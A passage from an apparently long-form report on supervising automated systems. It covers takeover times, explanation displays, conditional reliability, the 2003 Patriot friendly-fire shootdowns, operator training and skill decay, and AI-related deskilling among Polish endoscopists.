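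Few uncrewed ships have yet had accidents to learn from, so Lynch and colleagues examined a drone crash. In June 2018 a British crew was flying a Watchkeeper surveillance drone from a ground station at West Wales Airport during a training exercise. Five people were in the room, including two pilots and an instructor. The first pilot decided to land early because of gusting crosswinds and expected that the drone might need several attempts. The British military's Defence Safety Authority investigated and found that the drone touched down, but its computer did not register the contact and began an automatic climb to try again. The first pilot saw the drone heading over the grass beside the runway, thought it was on the ground and cut the engine. The drone was already in the air and glided into a tree.

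The pilot cut the drone's engine because he thought it was rolling off the runway, when it was already airborne. Cutting the engine is a sensible way to stop an aircraft that is leaving the runway, but he had misunderstood both the scene and what the drone was doing at that moment. Someone standing on the airfield could have heard the engine note rise and seen that the wheels were off the ground.

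Lynch and colleagues used the psychologist Ulric Neisser's 1976 perceptual cycle model to work out why the decision made sense at the time. In this model, information from the world triggers an expectation based on past experience, the expectation guides what the person does and looks at next, and the result supplies new information. The cycle can correct a mistaken expectation, but it can also sustain one, because a person who believes the drone is on the ground looks for signs of where it is rolling. The team compared a model of the landing as it happened with one of the landing as it should have happened, and concluded that the operators' situation awareness, clearly defined roles, training and interface design all mattered.

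A single accident, reconstructed from an official report, can show how such an error happens but not how often. Lynch and colleagues cite a review of 68 accidents involving US military drones between 2011 and 2014. Unsafe acts made up 38% of the causal factors, and errors of judgment and decision made up 53% of those acts, or about a fifth of all the causal factors. They caution that drones and ships differ enough to limit how far findings about one apply to the other.

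Remote operators also gain some advantages. A Waymo agent, unlike a driver, can rewind the footage. For a ship's remote operator, though, the extra sensor data may increase workload, and she still has to know which data to look at.

### How long it takes to rebuild the picture

Most of the evidence on how long people need to take over comes from drivers of partly automated cars, who watch passively or do something else until the car hands control back. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, measured from the request, or from the event that calls for action, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or looking at another task, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had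 already been through one takeover in the experiment. Conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, so planners need to allow a larger margin above the average in those conditions.

A short takeover time may reflect how urgent the experimenters made the situation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

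A driver can grab the wheel before she knows what is around her, so none of these figures measures understanding. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested understanding more directly in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was moving relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, until this leveled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

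Physical control takes even longer to settle. *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over.

| What the researchers measured | Time | Study |
|---|---|---|
| First action on the controls, average across studies | About 2.7 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
| Taking over with no urgency | About 2 to 26 seconds | Eriksson and Stanton |
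| Knowing where the surrounding cars are | 7 to 12 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
| Judging how fast those cars are moving | 20 seconds or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Steering steadily again | 35 to 40 seconds | Merat and colleagues |

An organization that allows its operators three seconds because "takeover takes three seconds" has allowed time for only one of the four steps of an intervention, a quick action. It has assumed that the operators have already noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do.

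These times don't transfer directly to a remote operator. She may need longer, because a driver has been in the car for the whole trip, while she may have been looking at another car in another city a moment before. The people in Lu's study were also paying attention from the first frame, and someone who has been bored for an hour may not be. But a remote operator often has a much narrower task. She doesn't need to know the speed of every car on the road to say whether a bus's lights are flashing.

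Less evidence has been published on remote operators. Waymo puts the average time from a car's request to the delivery of advice at "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's review. This average doesn't show how long the slow cases take. Like takeover time, which measures how soon a driver touches the wheel, it measures only how soon an answer arrives, so the Austin agent's reply would count toward it however little the agent had understood. To learn how long understanding takes, a company would have to compare response times with the share of correct answers. It would have to do this separately for each type of request, because a yes-or-no question about a traffic cone is likely to need much less time than a path through the scene of a fire.

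### What displays and explanations can supply

A display can restore some of what an operator loses by being remote, such as a wider view or the sound of a siren. It can also show things that were never visible from the driver's seat, including the machine's current mode, its next planned move and the reasons for it.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) varied how much a display revealed about a program's reasoning and uncertainty. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on a series of missions. For each mission the program recommended two plans, ranked, but in three missions out of eight the ranking was wrong because the program had not taken account of outside information, such as the commander's intent. When the display revealed more, participants were better at accepting good recommendations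 and rejecting bad ones. They took no longer to respond, and their workload did not rise.

Their trust in the program also rose, which is welcome only if people still reject its mistakes. In other experiments, reported by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with advice from a system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations brought no further significant improvement. The explanations evidently persuaded people, because a wrong answer with reasons looks more considered than a wrong answer alone.

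*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, helps reconcile these results. They gave people mazes to solve with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the system's answer easy to check. People tended not to check the answer when doing so with the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze. An explanation seems to help an operator if it shows her what to check, but an explanation that only gives her a reason to agree seems to mislead her.

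For the school bus, a message such as "signals probably inactive, 90% confidence" (an illustrative figure) would be the persuasive kind of explanation. A display that is easier to check might enlarge the bus's lights and stop arm and replay the last several seconds, long enough to include some flashes. It could have separate questions for the type of vehicle and the signals, include "can't tell" as an answer, and show beside each option what the car will do next. The video would help the agent understand the scene, and the labels would help them understand how the car will respond. No published trial has compared such a screen with the one in use in Austin, whose layout is not public. It would also take longer to read, but a few more seconds matter very little when the car has already stopped behind a school bus's signals.

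## How can operators learn to predict when conditions will cause trouble?

Operators need some idea of which scenes to check closely before a clearer screen can help them. An overall accuracy figure, such as "right 99% of the time", helps little with this because a machine's errors cluster in particular weather, places and kinds of input.

### From one figure to a table

Conditional reliability is the share of cases in which a system is right when a given condition holds. The overall figure is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

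overall reliability = sum, over all conditions, of (share of cases in that condition × reliability in that condition)

Suppose a robotaxi company tests how well its cars recognize lane closures, and the cars make 100 errors in 10,000 encounters. The company can truthfully advertise 99% reliability, but sorting the same tests by condition shows that the cars are less reliable in some conditions than in others. All figures and entries in this table are illustrative.

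| Condition | Errors in tests | Expected failure | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 16 in 8,000 (0.2%) | Misses a cone that has fallen over | A gap in a row of cones | Answer the car's request as usual |
| Dry night | 15 in 1,500 (1%) | Misses cones without reflective bands | Work lights on the video, few cones in the 3D picture | Compare the two views before answering |
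| Heavy rain | 40 in 400 (10%) | Mistakes spray for an obstacle, or misses low cones | Objects flicker in the 3D picture | Close the affected street to the fleet |
| Someone directing traffic by hand | 29 in 100 (29%) | Ignores an officer, or obeys a bystander | A person standing in the junction | Hold the car until the person's role is clear |

An operator who knows only the overall figure would give the same attention to a car in dry daylight as to one facing an officer's hand signals, although the second car is 145 times as likely to be wrong. The overall figure can also change without any change to the software. In a stormy week, with half the closures in heavy rain and half in dry daylight, the cars would misread about 5% of the closures.

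To build such a table, testers must record the conditions and result of each trial. Engineers can then work out what typically goes wrong, and experienced operators can describe how it looks from the desk. Someone must also choose the response and give operators the authority to carry it out. Rows with few trials need a wide margin because a condition with no errors in 60 trials could still have a true error rate of about 5%. The company has to repeat the tests after any software release that changes the car's behavior.

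The calculation becomes unreliable when an opponent can choose the conditions. Hand signals made up only 1% of the test encounters, but a prankster who discovers that the cars follow strangers' signals can wave at every car on the street. Those cars would have an error rate of 29% or worse, since he will also try gestures that nobody tested.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, similarly argues that certification of weapons before a contract award should establish where commanders can trust a system and under what conditions it will most likely fail. ARI regards brittleness as a design problem that operators cannot be expected to solve. That is fair, but a buyer can also have the relevant test results and fail to pass them on to crews, as the US Army did with Patriot.

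### Two aircraft in eleven days

Patriot is an air and missile defense system that the Army has used since the early 1980s. In its semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorize each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the Army psychologist John Hawley, who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to an older system called Safeguard. Safeguard was built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot works in a lower and much more crowded part of the sky. Early studies that Hawley worked on found Patriot's software too "brittle" for automatic use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode.

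The Army changed its mind about automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception, so Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, and the Army was delighted with the results. But it had some reason for caution, because Patriots had fired at false targets during the war, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, and Hawley recalls reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

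Early on March 23, 2003, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado as it descended toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but received no answer, and the crew fired in self-defense.

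The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit instruments did not reveal. Several other weaknesses turned this fault into a shootdown:

- Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
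- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- The crew had trained on generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's actual weapons or to false alarms.

The British board thought that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. US Central Command found no negligence and blamed the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, which seems more accurate, since a single broken part should not be enough to get an aircraft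 shot down.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On April 2, according to Hawley (2017), radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, and either did not know or forgot that in automatic mode the first launcher to become ready would fire. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was 30, according to Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004). An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

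In Hawley's 2007 report, by contrast, the second error was that the system classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The later account is more specific, and the difference affects which checks belong in a table of conditions. A crew that knows the software can mistake a jet for a missile should examine the track's speed and height. If interference can create a false track, the crew should check whether any other radar detects it.

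### What the crews had learned

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles. Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully fix these problems and that operator training and procedures never covered them. Testers tended to label such problems as training issues for someone to handle later, but usually no one handled them.

The crews instead learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Their training consisted largely of what Army investigators called "rote drills". Crews practiced air battles much as they practiced setting up the equipment, and the Army certified them for performing the routines correctly. After 1991 the Army also cut the training and used less experienced crews. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*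 (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had atrophied.

This preparation was a poor match for conditions in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that trusting the software would make sense under heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, Patriot crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 per missile. The board considered Patriot a substantial success at missile defense because it intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth.

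The board also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky. The Army and its partners therefore knew about several of the dangerous conditions before the war, but the crew in Kuwait saw a missile on its display and had little reason to doubt it.

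Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, a version of which appeared as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). By his own recollection, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. However, a general warning about automation is easier to get right than a forecast of which aircraft will be hit. Hawley himself says his profession can predict the kinds of error that will occur much better than their timing or number.

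### A good classifier in a friendly sky

The ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles has a large effect on how far a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of hostile missiles and wrongly labels 0.1% of friendly aircraft as hostile. The share of its alarms that are right is

correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)

where the correct alarms are the number of missiles × 0.99 and the false alarms are the number of friendly aircraft × 0.001. The table applies the same classifier to two illustrative skies.

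| | Equal numbers | Mostly friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile missiles | 500 | 2 |
| Friendly aircraft | 500 | 4,000 |
| Correct alarms expected | 495 | 1.98 |
| False alarms expected | 0.5 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99.9% | 33% |

A crew trained in the first scenario would see about one false alarm in a thousand and would reasonably learn to fire whenever the system raised an alarm. In the second scenario, two out of three alarms point at a friendly aircraft, although the classifier is just as accurate. The crew cannot learn this from the classifier's accuracy figures or from a simulator full of missiles, so someone has to tell them how many friendly aircraft are flying.

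The actual record shows the same contrast. American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. That is one aircraft lost per 20,500 sorties or so, which sounds excellent, but such errors are too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, the Army would have needed more than 60,000 friendly test flights without a mistake.

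If the missile might carry a chemical warhead, a 33% chance that an alarm is right is more than enough reason for the crew to act. The calculation also shows how much a second source of evidence helps. If a further check clears 95% of the friendly aircraft and wrongly clears 1% of the missiles, the expected false alarms fall from 4 to 0.2, and about 91% of the remaining alarms are right.

That improvement depends on the second check failing for different reasons from the first. The Tornado's crew did not have this protection. Patriot's computer had already counted the missing identification reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the Patriot crew gained no new evidence by seeing that the track had not replied. A link to headquarters might have given them some.

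### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, improving the shared air picture, giving aircraft safe return corridors and giving operators more control over launches. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory asked the Army to redesign the operators' role and develop more expert crews. The British recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment after takeoff and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every type of failure.

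The U.S. Army (2004) reported in December 2004 that it had modified hardware, software and procedures. It later tried a new battalion-level coordination center to give the people making the firing decision a fuller picture than two soldiers in a van could have. But when Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for a test of the new software in 2005 and 2006, the soldiers completed the training events without reaching the performance goals. During the test, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent".

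By 2017 Hawley reported some progress. The Army accepted that the system was sometimes wrong, and trainees practiced incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to query the computer's classification. But the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

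Soldiers themselves seem to see incomplete understanding of a system as a serious problem. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) asked 29 Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 the most harmful. Incomplete understanding of how the system works, including its limitations, averaged 6.9, while automation bias averaged only 3.0. The soldiers may have been right that better understanding would cure much of the bias, but people who accept a machine's answers too readily are also unlikely to notice that they do. Warrant officers, who specialize in the system, were more concerned about bias than the others, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

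### Does telling people help?

People do not seem to work out conditional reliability very well on their own. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. Participants caught roughly the same share of failures regardless of the display's reliability. They overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when they were busy. An operator's workload therefore belongs among the conditions in the table, because it affects how many of the machine's errors she misses.

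One way to help operators predict trouble is to tell them where the automation is unreliable. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested this with air traffic controllers who used an automated tool to spot aircraft on conflicting courses. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when some aircraft departed from their flight plans, and one group learned this beforehand in a short briefing. The briefed controllers trusted the tool less in the difficult traffic, as intended, but performed no better overall than the others. They reported more conflicts, both real and false, which suggests that they had become more willing to report a conflict but no better at telling real ones from false ones.

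Whether that shift is useful depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A controller who separates two aircraft unnecessarily wastes some fuel. A missile crew that became readier to see threats would shoot down more friendly aircraft, so its briefing would have to make the crew less ready to see them.

In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants how the automation's reliability depended on context. The participants were monitoring constantly and highly reliable automation, the condition in which Parasuraman and colleagues had found that people performed worst. They caught significantly more failures than people in earlier experiments, apparently because they understood the automation better and divided their attention more efficiently. Because the comparison was across experiments,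 differences between the groups may account for some of the gain.

Experiencing a failure teaches operators something different from being warned about it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group checked the alarms more carefully afterward and made fewer errors of omission, but they were as likely as the others to accept a wrong diagnosis. Skitka's briefing on automation bias, in contrast, reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The samples and tasks differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but operators may need practice with each type of failure that matters. For example, a crew that has seen Patriot misidentify a jet may not be ready for it to display a track where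 no object exists.

Researchers have since applied the idea to AI models. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people made predictions on real examples, then saw similar examples and worked out their own rule about when the AI does well. The researchers used a simulated AI whose weak areas they had set, so they could check whether each person had learned the right lesson. They warned that an employer could misuse the method by choosing false examples that make the AI look better than it is.

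*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) used an algorithm to find the kinds of cases in which people relied on an AI model too much or too little, described these in words and taught them to users. The lessons made people more accurate on a task with road images. A simpler introduction produced no significant gain, so practice alone probably does not explain the improvement. Adding a recommendation to each image about whether to rely on the AI brought no further benefit and lengthened the average decision from 5.9 to 7.6 seconds.

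The same method failed on multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers attributed this to the wide gap between human and AI accuracy and to the explanations that the model, GPT-3.5, already supplied. When a model is far better than its users, overruling it may rarely help, and people may not know enough to recognize when it would. This is a problem for organizations that hope to use such lessons with today's much stronger models. The lessons seem most likely to help where the operator has something the machine lacks, such as a better view of a dark junction or knowledge of a friendly flight plan.

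### When the table has no row

No organization can list every condition in advance, because nobody will think of some of them and the known ones combine in so many ways. Ten features that are each present or absent, such as rain, darkness and roadworks, make 1,024 combinations, and a system that copes with each feature alone may fail when three of them occur together.

The machine can also deteriorate without warning. The operator must then infer the change from errors that are sparse and partly random, as *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* points out. Suppose an aid drops from 90% reliability to 85%. The operator should expect three errors in the next 20 cases instead of two, but an aid that is still 90% reliable makes three or more errors in 20 cases about a third of the time. Even over 100 cases, it makes 15 or more errors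 about 7% of the time. By pooling results from all its operators, the organization can detect the change much sooner than any one of them could.

An operator can learn to recognize signs that the system may have left its tested conditions, even when she cannot name the cause. Two sources, such as the video and the 3D picture, may conflict. A label may keep changing, or an object may move in a way that does not fit its label. Requests may suddenly arrive from many vehicles at once. Some signs are available before anything happens. The Patriot battery in Kuwait, for example, lacked a data link and a set of identification codes well before the Tornado appeared. Neither gap proved that a later track would be false, but together they were a reason to trust the display less that night.

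An operator who sees such a sign needs a default safe action that she can take without first working out what is wrong. For example, a remote agent can keep a stopped car where it is and answer "can't tell". She can decide how readily to do this by comparing the costs. If, for illustration, holding the car costs $20 in delay and a wrong go-ahead costs $10,000 on average, she should hold it whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds 0.2%. She cannot estimate chances that finely, so in practice any definite doubt is enough reason to hold the car.

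Deciding what to do is much harder when waiting can kill. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This protected aircraft, but crews often have too little time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is approaching, and Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The safe action for such a system has to differ by type of threat, and someone has to decide what it is before the shift starts.

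The default must also work as the operator expects. Putting the launchers on standby was a sensible way to get a second look, but in automatic mode the order that ended the standby was also an order to fire. Crews therefore need to practice entering and leaving the safe state in every mode they may use. Operators should log what prompted each use of the default so that engineers can test the condition and add it to the table.

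## How should operators be trained, and how do they keep their skills?

An operator who has never practiced a default safe action may fail to carry it out under pressure. Some organizations leave operators to get much of this practice on the job. Scheff, Phillips and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than two dozen US Navy and Marine pilots for *Lessons Learned from Aviators to Support Advanced Teaming and Training* and found that crews sometimes learn a new system from a slide presentation and then try it on a live flight. The pilots wanted to use new technology in a simulator first.

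### From selection to certification

A course for remote operators of robotaxis could run in this order:

| Stage | What the operator learns | What she can do at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | What the job is like, including quiet hours and night shifts | Complete a trial session at a simulated desk |
| How the system works | What it senses, what it aims for, its modes and its known weak conditions | Predict what the car will do next in recorded scenes |
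| Normal supervision | Reading the screens, answering routine requests, keeping the log | Handle an ordinary mix of requests accurately |
| Simulated failures | How missed alarms, wrong labels and frozen video look from the desk | Find a fault that no alarm announces |
| Handover | Taking control, giving it back, passing a case to a colleague | State the car's mode and next move before acting |
| Team communication | Who decides what, and how to question a colleague's decision | Work through an incident with a supervisor and a field crew |
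| Certification | How to apply the earlier stages to unfamiliar cases | Pass unseen scenarios, then work live beside an experienced colleague |
| Refreshers | Rare failures, and skills that daily work doesn't use | Pass a fresh set of unseen scenarios |

*Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar progression for soldiers who direct a swarm of drones. Trainees first learn what the drones can do in simple and complex surroundings, then how this changes as the surroundings change. Finally, they plan and run simulated missions and get feedback on whether they stepped in at the right times. In one example, the drones handle three tasks alone in calm surroundings but only one when the scene is crowded and changing fast. This is a proposal for an experiment, so it has no results yet.

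There is less evidence on how to select operators. Hawley and colleagues argued that supervising automation differs enough from doing the work manually that employers should change whom they select as well as how they train. They also admitted that in many settings, including air defense, nobody understood well how to prepare people for the role.

In the handover stage, instructors need to watch for trainees who act before they understand the scene. Drivers in simulators touch the wheel within a few seconds, well before they know where the other cars are, and a remote operator can click too early in the same way. An operator who doesn't have time to work out what is happening should start with a rehearsed holding action.

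Operators still need training after they pass the exam. Patriot soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment. Learning to interpret its behavior took a lot more training after certification. Pony.ai's practice of following a one-month course with six months of one-on-one supervision therefore seems sensible.

### Meeting failures in training

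The simulated-failure stage has fairly direct experimental support. Psychologists in Berlin used a simulated spacecraft life-support system that normally ran itself. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Operators could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an earlier experiment with 24 participants that Bahner and Manzey ran with Hüper and published in full in 2008. All the participants were told that the diagnostic aid might fail, but only some encountered false diagnoses during training. These participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were still somewhat complacent and did not look at the readings more often while the aid was silent. Participants who followed a false diagnosis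 in the test tended to have checked the least.

The second experiment used missed alarms instead. In training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the participants, while the others were only warned. Everyone then worked through a 100-minute session with 14 faults. The aid announced the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the participants who had only been warned, 80% failed to catch that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

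When the aid missed another fault soon afterward, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned group had apparently learned from a single miss during the test what the others had learned in training. The training therefore helped mainly with the first failure, but in a real operation that failure may injure somebody.

The aid's last diagnosis was false, and 74% of participants ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Most had not checked every relevant reading, but a fifth of those who made the error had opened all the readings they needed to prove the aid wrong and still followed it. These people need practice in working out what the readings would look like if the diagnosis were false, because telling them to check more will not help.

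The participants in the second experiment were engineering students tested on the day they trained, so the results don't show how wary they would have been after six months with an aid that never failed. The aid also failed one time in five during training, far more often than any system a company would put on the road. An instructor can tell trainees the real rate, so that they learn to recognize a failure without expecting one every hour.

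It is less clear whether these results hold for advice from an AI model. The nearest evidence is from the onboarding studies, in which lessons about a model's weak areas made people more accurate with road images but not with exam questions. Unlike the Berlin training, those lessons did not surprise people with a failure during routine work. A modern model can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, which the Berlin aid could not do.

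Failure exercises can also reveal checks that trainees do not know how to make. In *Future of Maritime Autonomy*, Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam put 60 navigation students, in small groups, through an exercise on a simulated ship's bridge. The ship's GPS position drifted by 300 meters every two minutes, as it might in a cyberattack. Although the radar picture no longer matched the coastline on the chart, the students took eight minutes on average to notice, by which time the position was 1.2 kilometers out. Even those who noticed within three minutes struggled to work out the direction of the error. Several groups did not think to check their position with the radar or the gyrocompass.

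In a second exercise, the ship lost its rudder and engine on the way into port. The students could notice the failure within seconds, but the designers had made a collision unavoidable. This kind of scenario is useful for rehearsing emergency calls, but trainees who faced only such failures might conclude that noticing them makes no difference.

### Seven proposals for Patriot crews

Drzymala and colleagues identified six skills that a Patriot crew needs for supervisory control: operating the system, interpreting its data, situation awareness, decision-making, vigilance and crew resource management. The last is an aviation term for making good use of everyone and everything available to the crew. From 29 interviews and earlier research, they proposed seven changes to training:

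1. Measure the supervisory skills themselves, to a common standard, as well as outcomes such as missiles destroyed.
2. Teach why the system behaves as it does and where its limits lie, since existing training concentrates on procedures.
3. Give trainees an early mental model of the whole command structure, including who holds which information and authority.
4. Have teams talk through scenarios away from the equipment and trace the later consequences of each action.
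5. Teach crew coordination directly, because crews now work it out by trial and error in repeated exercises.
6. Teach which data and messages contribute to situation awareness, and where each one comes from.
7. Train soldiers in one another's roles before deployment, because at some point one person will have to do two jobs.

The researchers did not test any of these proposals. The first probably has to come before the other six, because nobody can tell whether those changes improve the skills without a way to measure them. Judging skill by outcomes is a poor substitute, since a crew may spare a friendly aircraft by luck.

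None of the seven deals with vigilance directly. Soldiers would need long, quiet watches to practice it, but they rarely get those before deployment. Once deployed, they may work for 12 to 24 hours at a time. A company with eight-hour shifts could include one full-length, mostly uneventful shift in its course, which would cost a day's wages per trainee. New operators would at least see how their attention fades.

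### Which skills fade

Skills decay at different rates when people stop using them. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps and picturing where the aircraft was.

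Airline pilots fly often, but automation now does much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, handled the aircraft reasonably well without automation, though only two said they ever practiced with all of it off.

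The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, a skill none of them practiced. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the approach by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Nearly all of them could still tune the radio equipment and reach the first beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

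The experimenters also introduced instrument faults and switched off the warnings that would have identified them. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 strayed from their assigned altitude. With false airspeed readings, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Pilots who had practiced with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such courses rehearse a few familiar failures.

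Partial automation caused errors. During an aborted landing, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand while the computer gave steering cues and managed the thrust, compared with 2 of 32 when they flew entirely by hand. Operators therefore need practice in partly automated modes as well as in full manual control.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, with no earlier score and no comparison group that still navigated by hand, so they inferred the loss of skill rather than observed it. The simulator copilot also withheld advice that a real one would give. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following along with the automation may preserve the skill, or weaker navigators may disengage sooner. With 16 pilots, the correlation is too uncertain to use for choosing recruits.

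The pilots' results suggest that refresher training for remote operators should spend more time on reasoning than on the controls. After a quiet month, an operator will probably remember where the buttons are, but she is more likely to have lost the habit of working out what the car will do next, or which second source could confirm what the screen shows.

### The Polish endoscopists

Medicine offers evidence from before and after automation was introduced. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of her performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one.

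Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days without the AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

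This observational study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, and the detection rate still fell. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed in other ways. She also notes that the study did not record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

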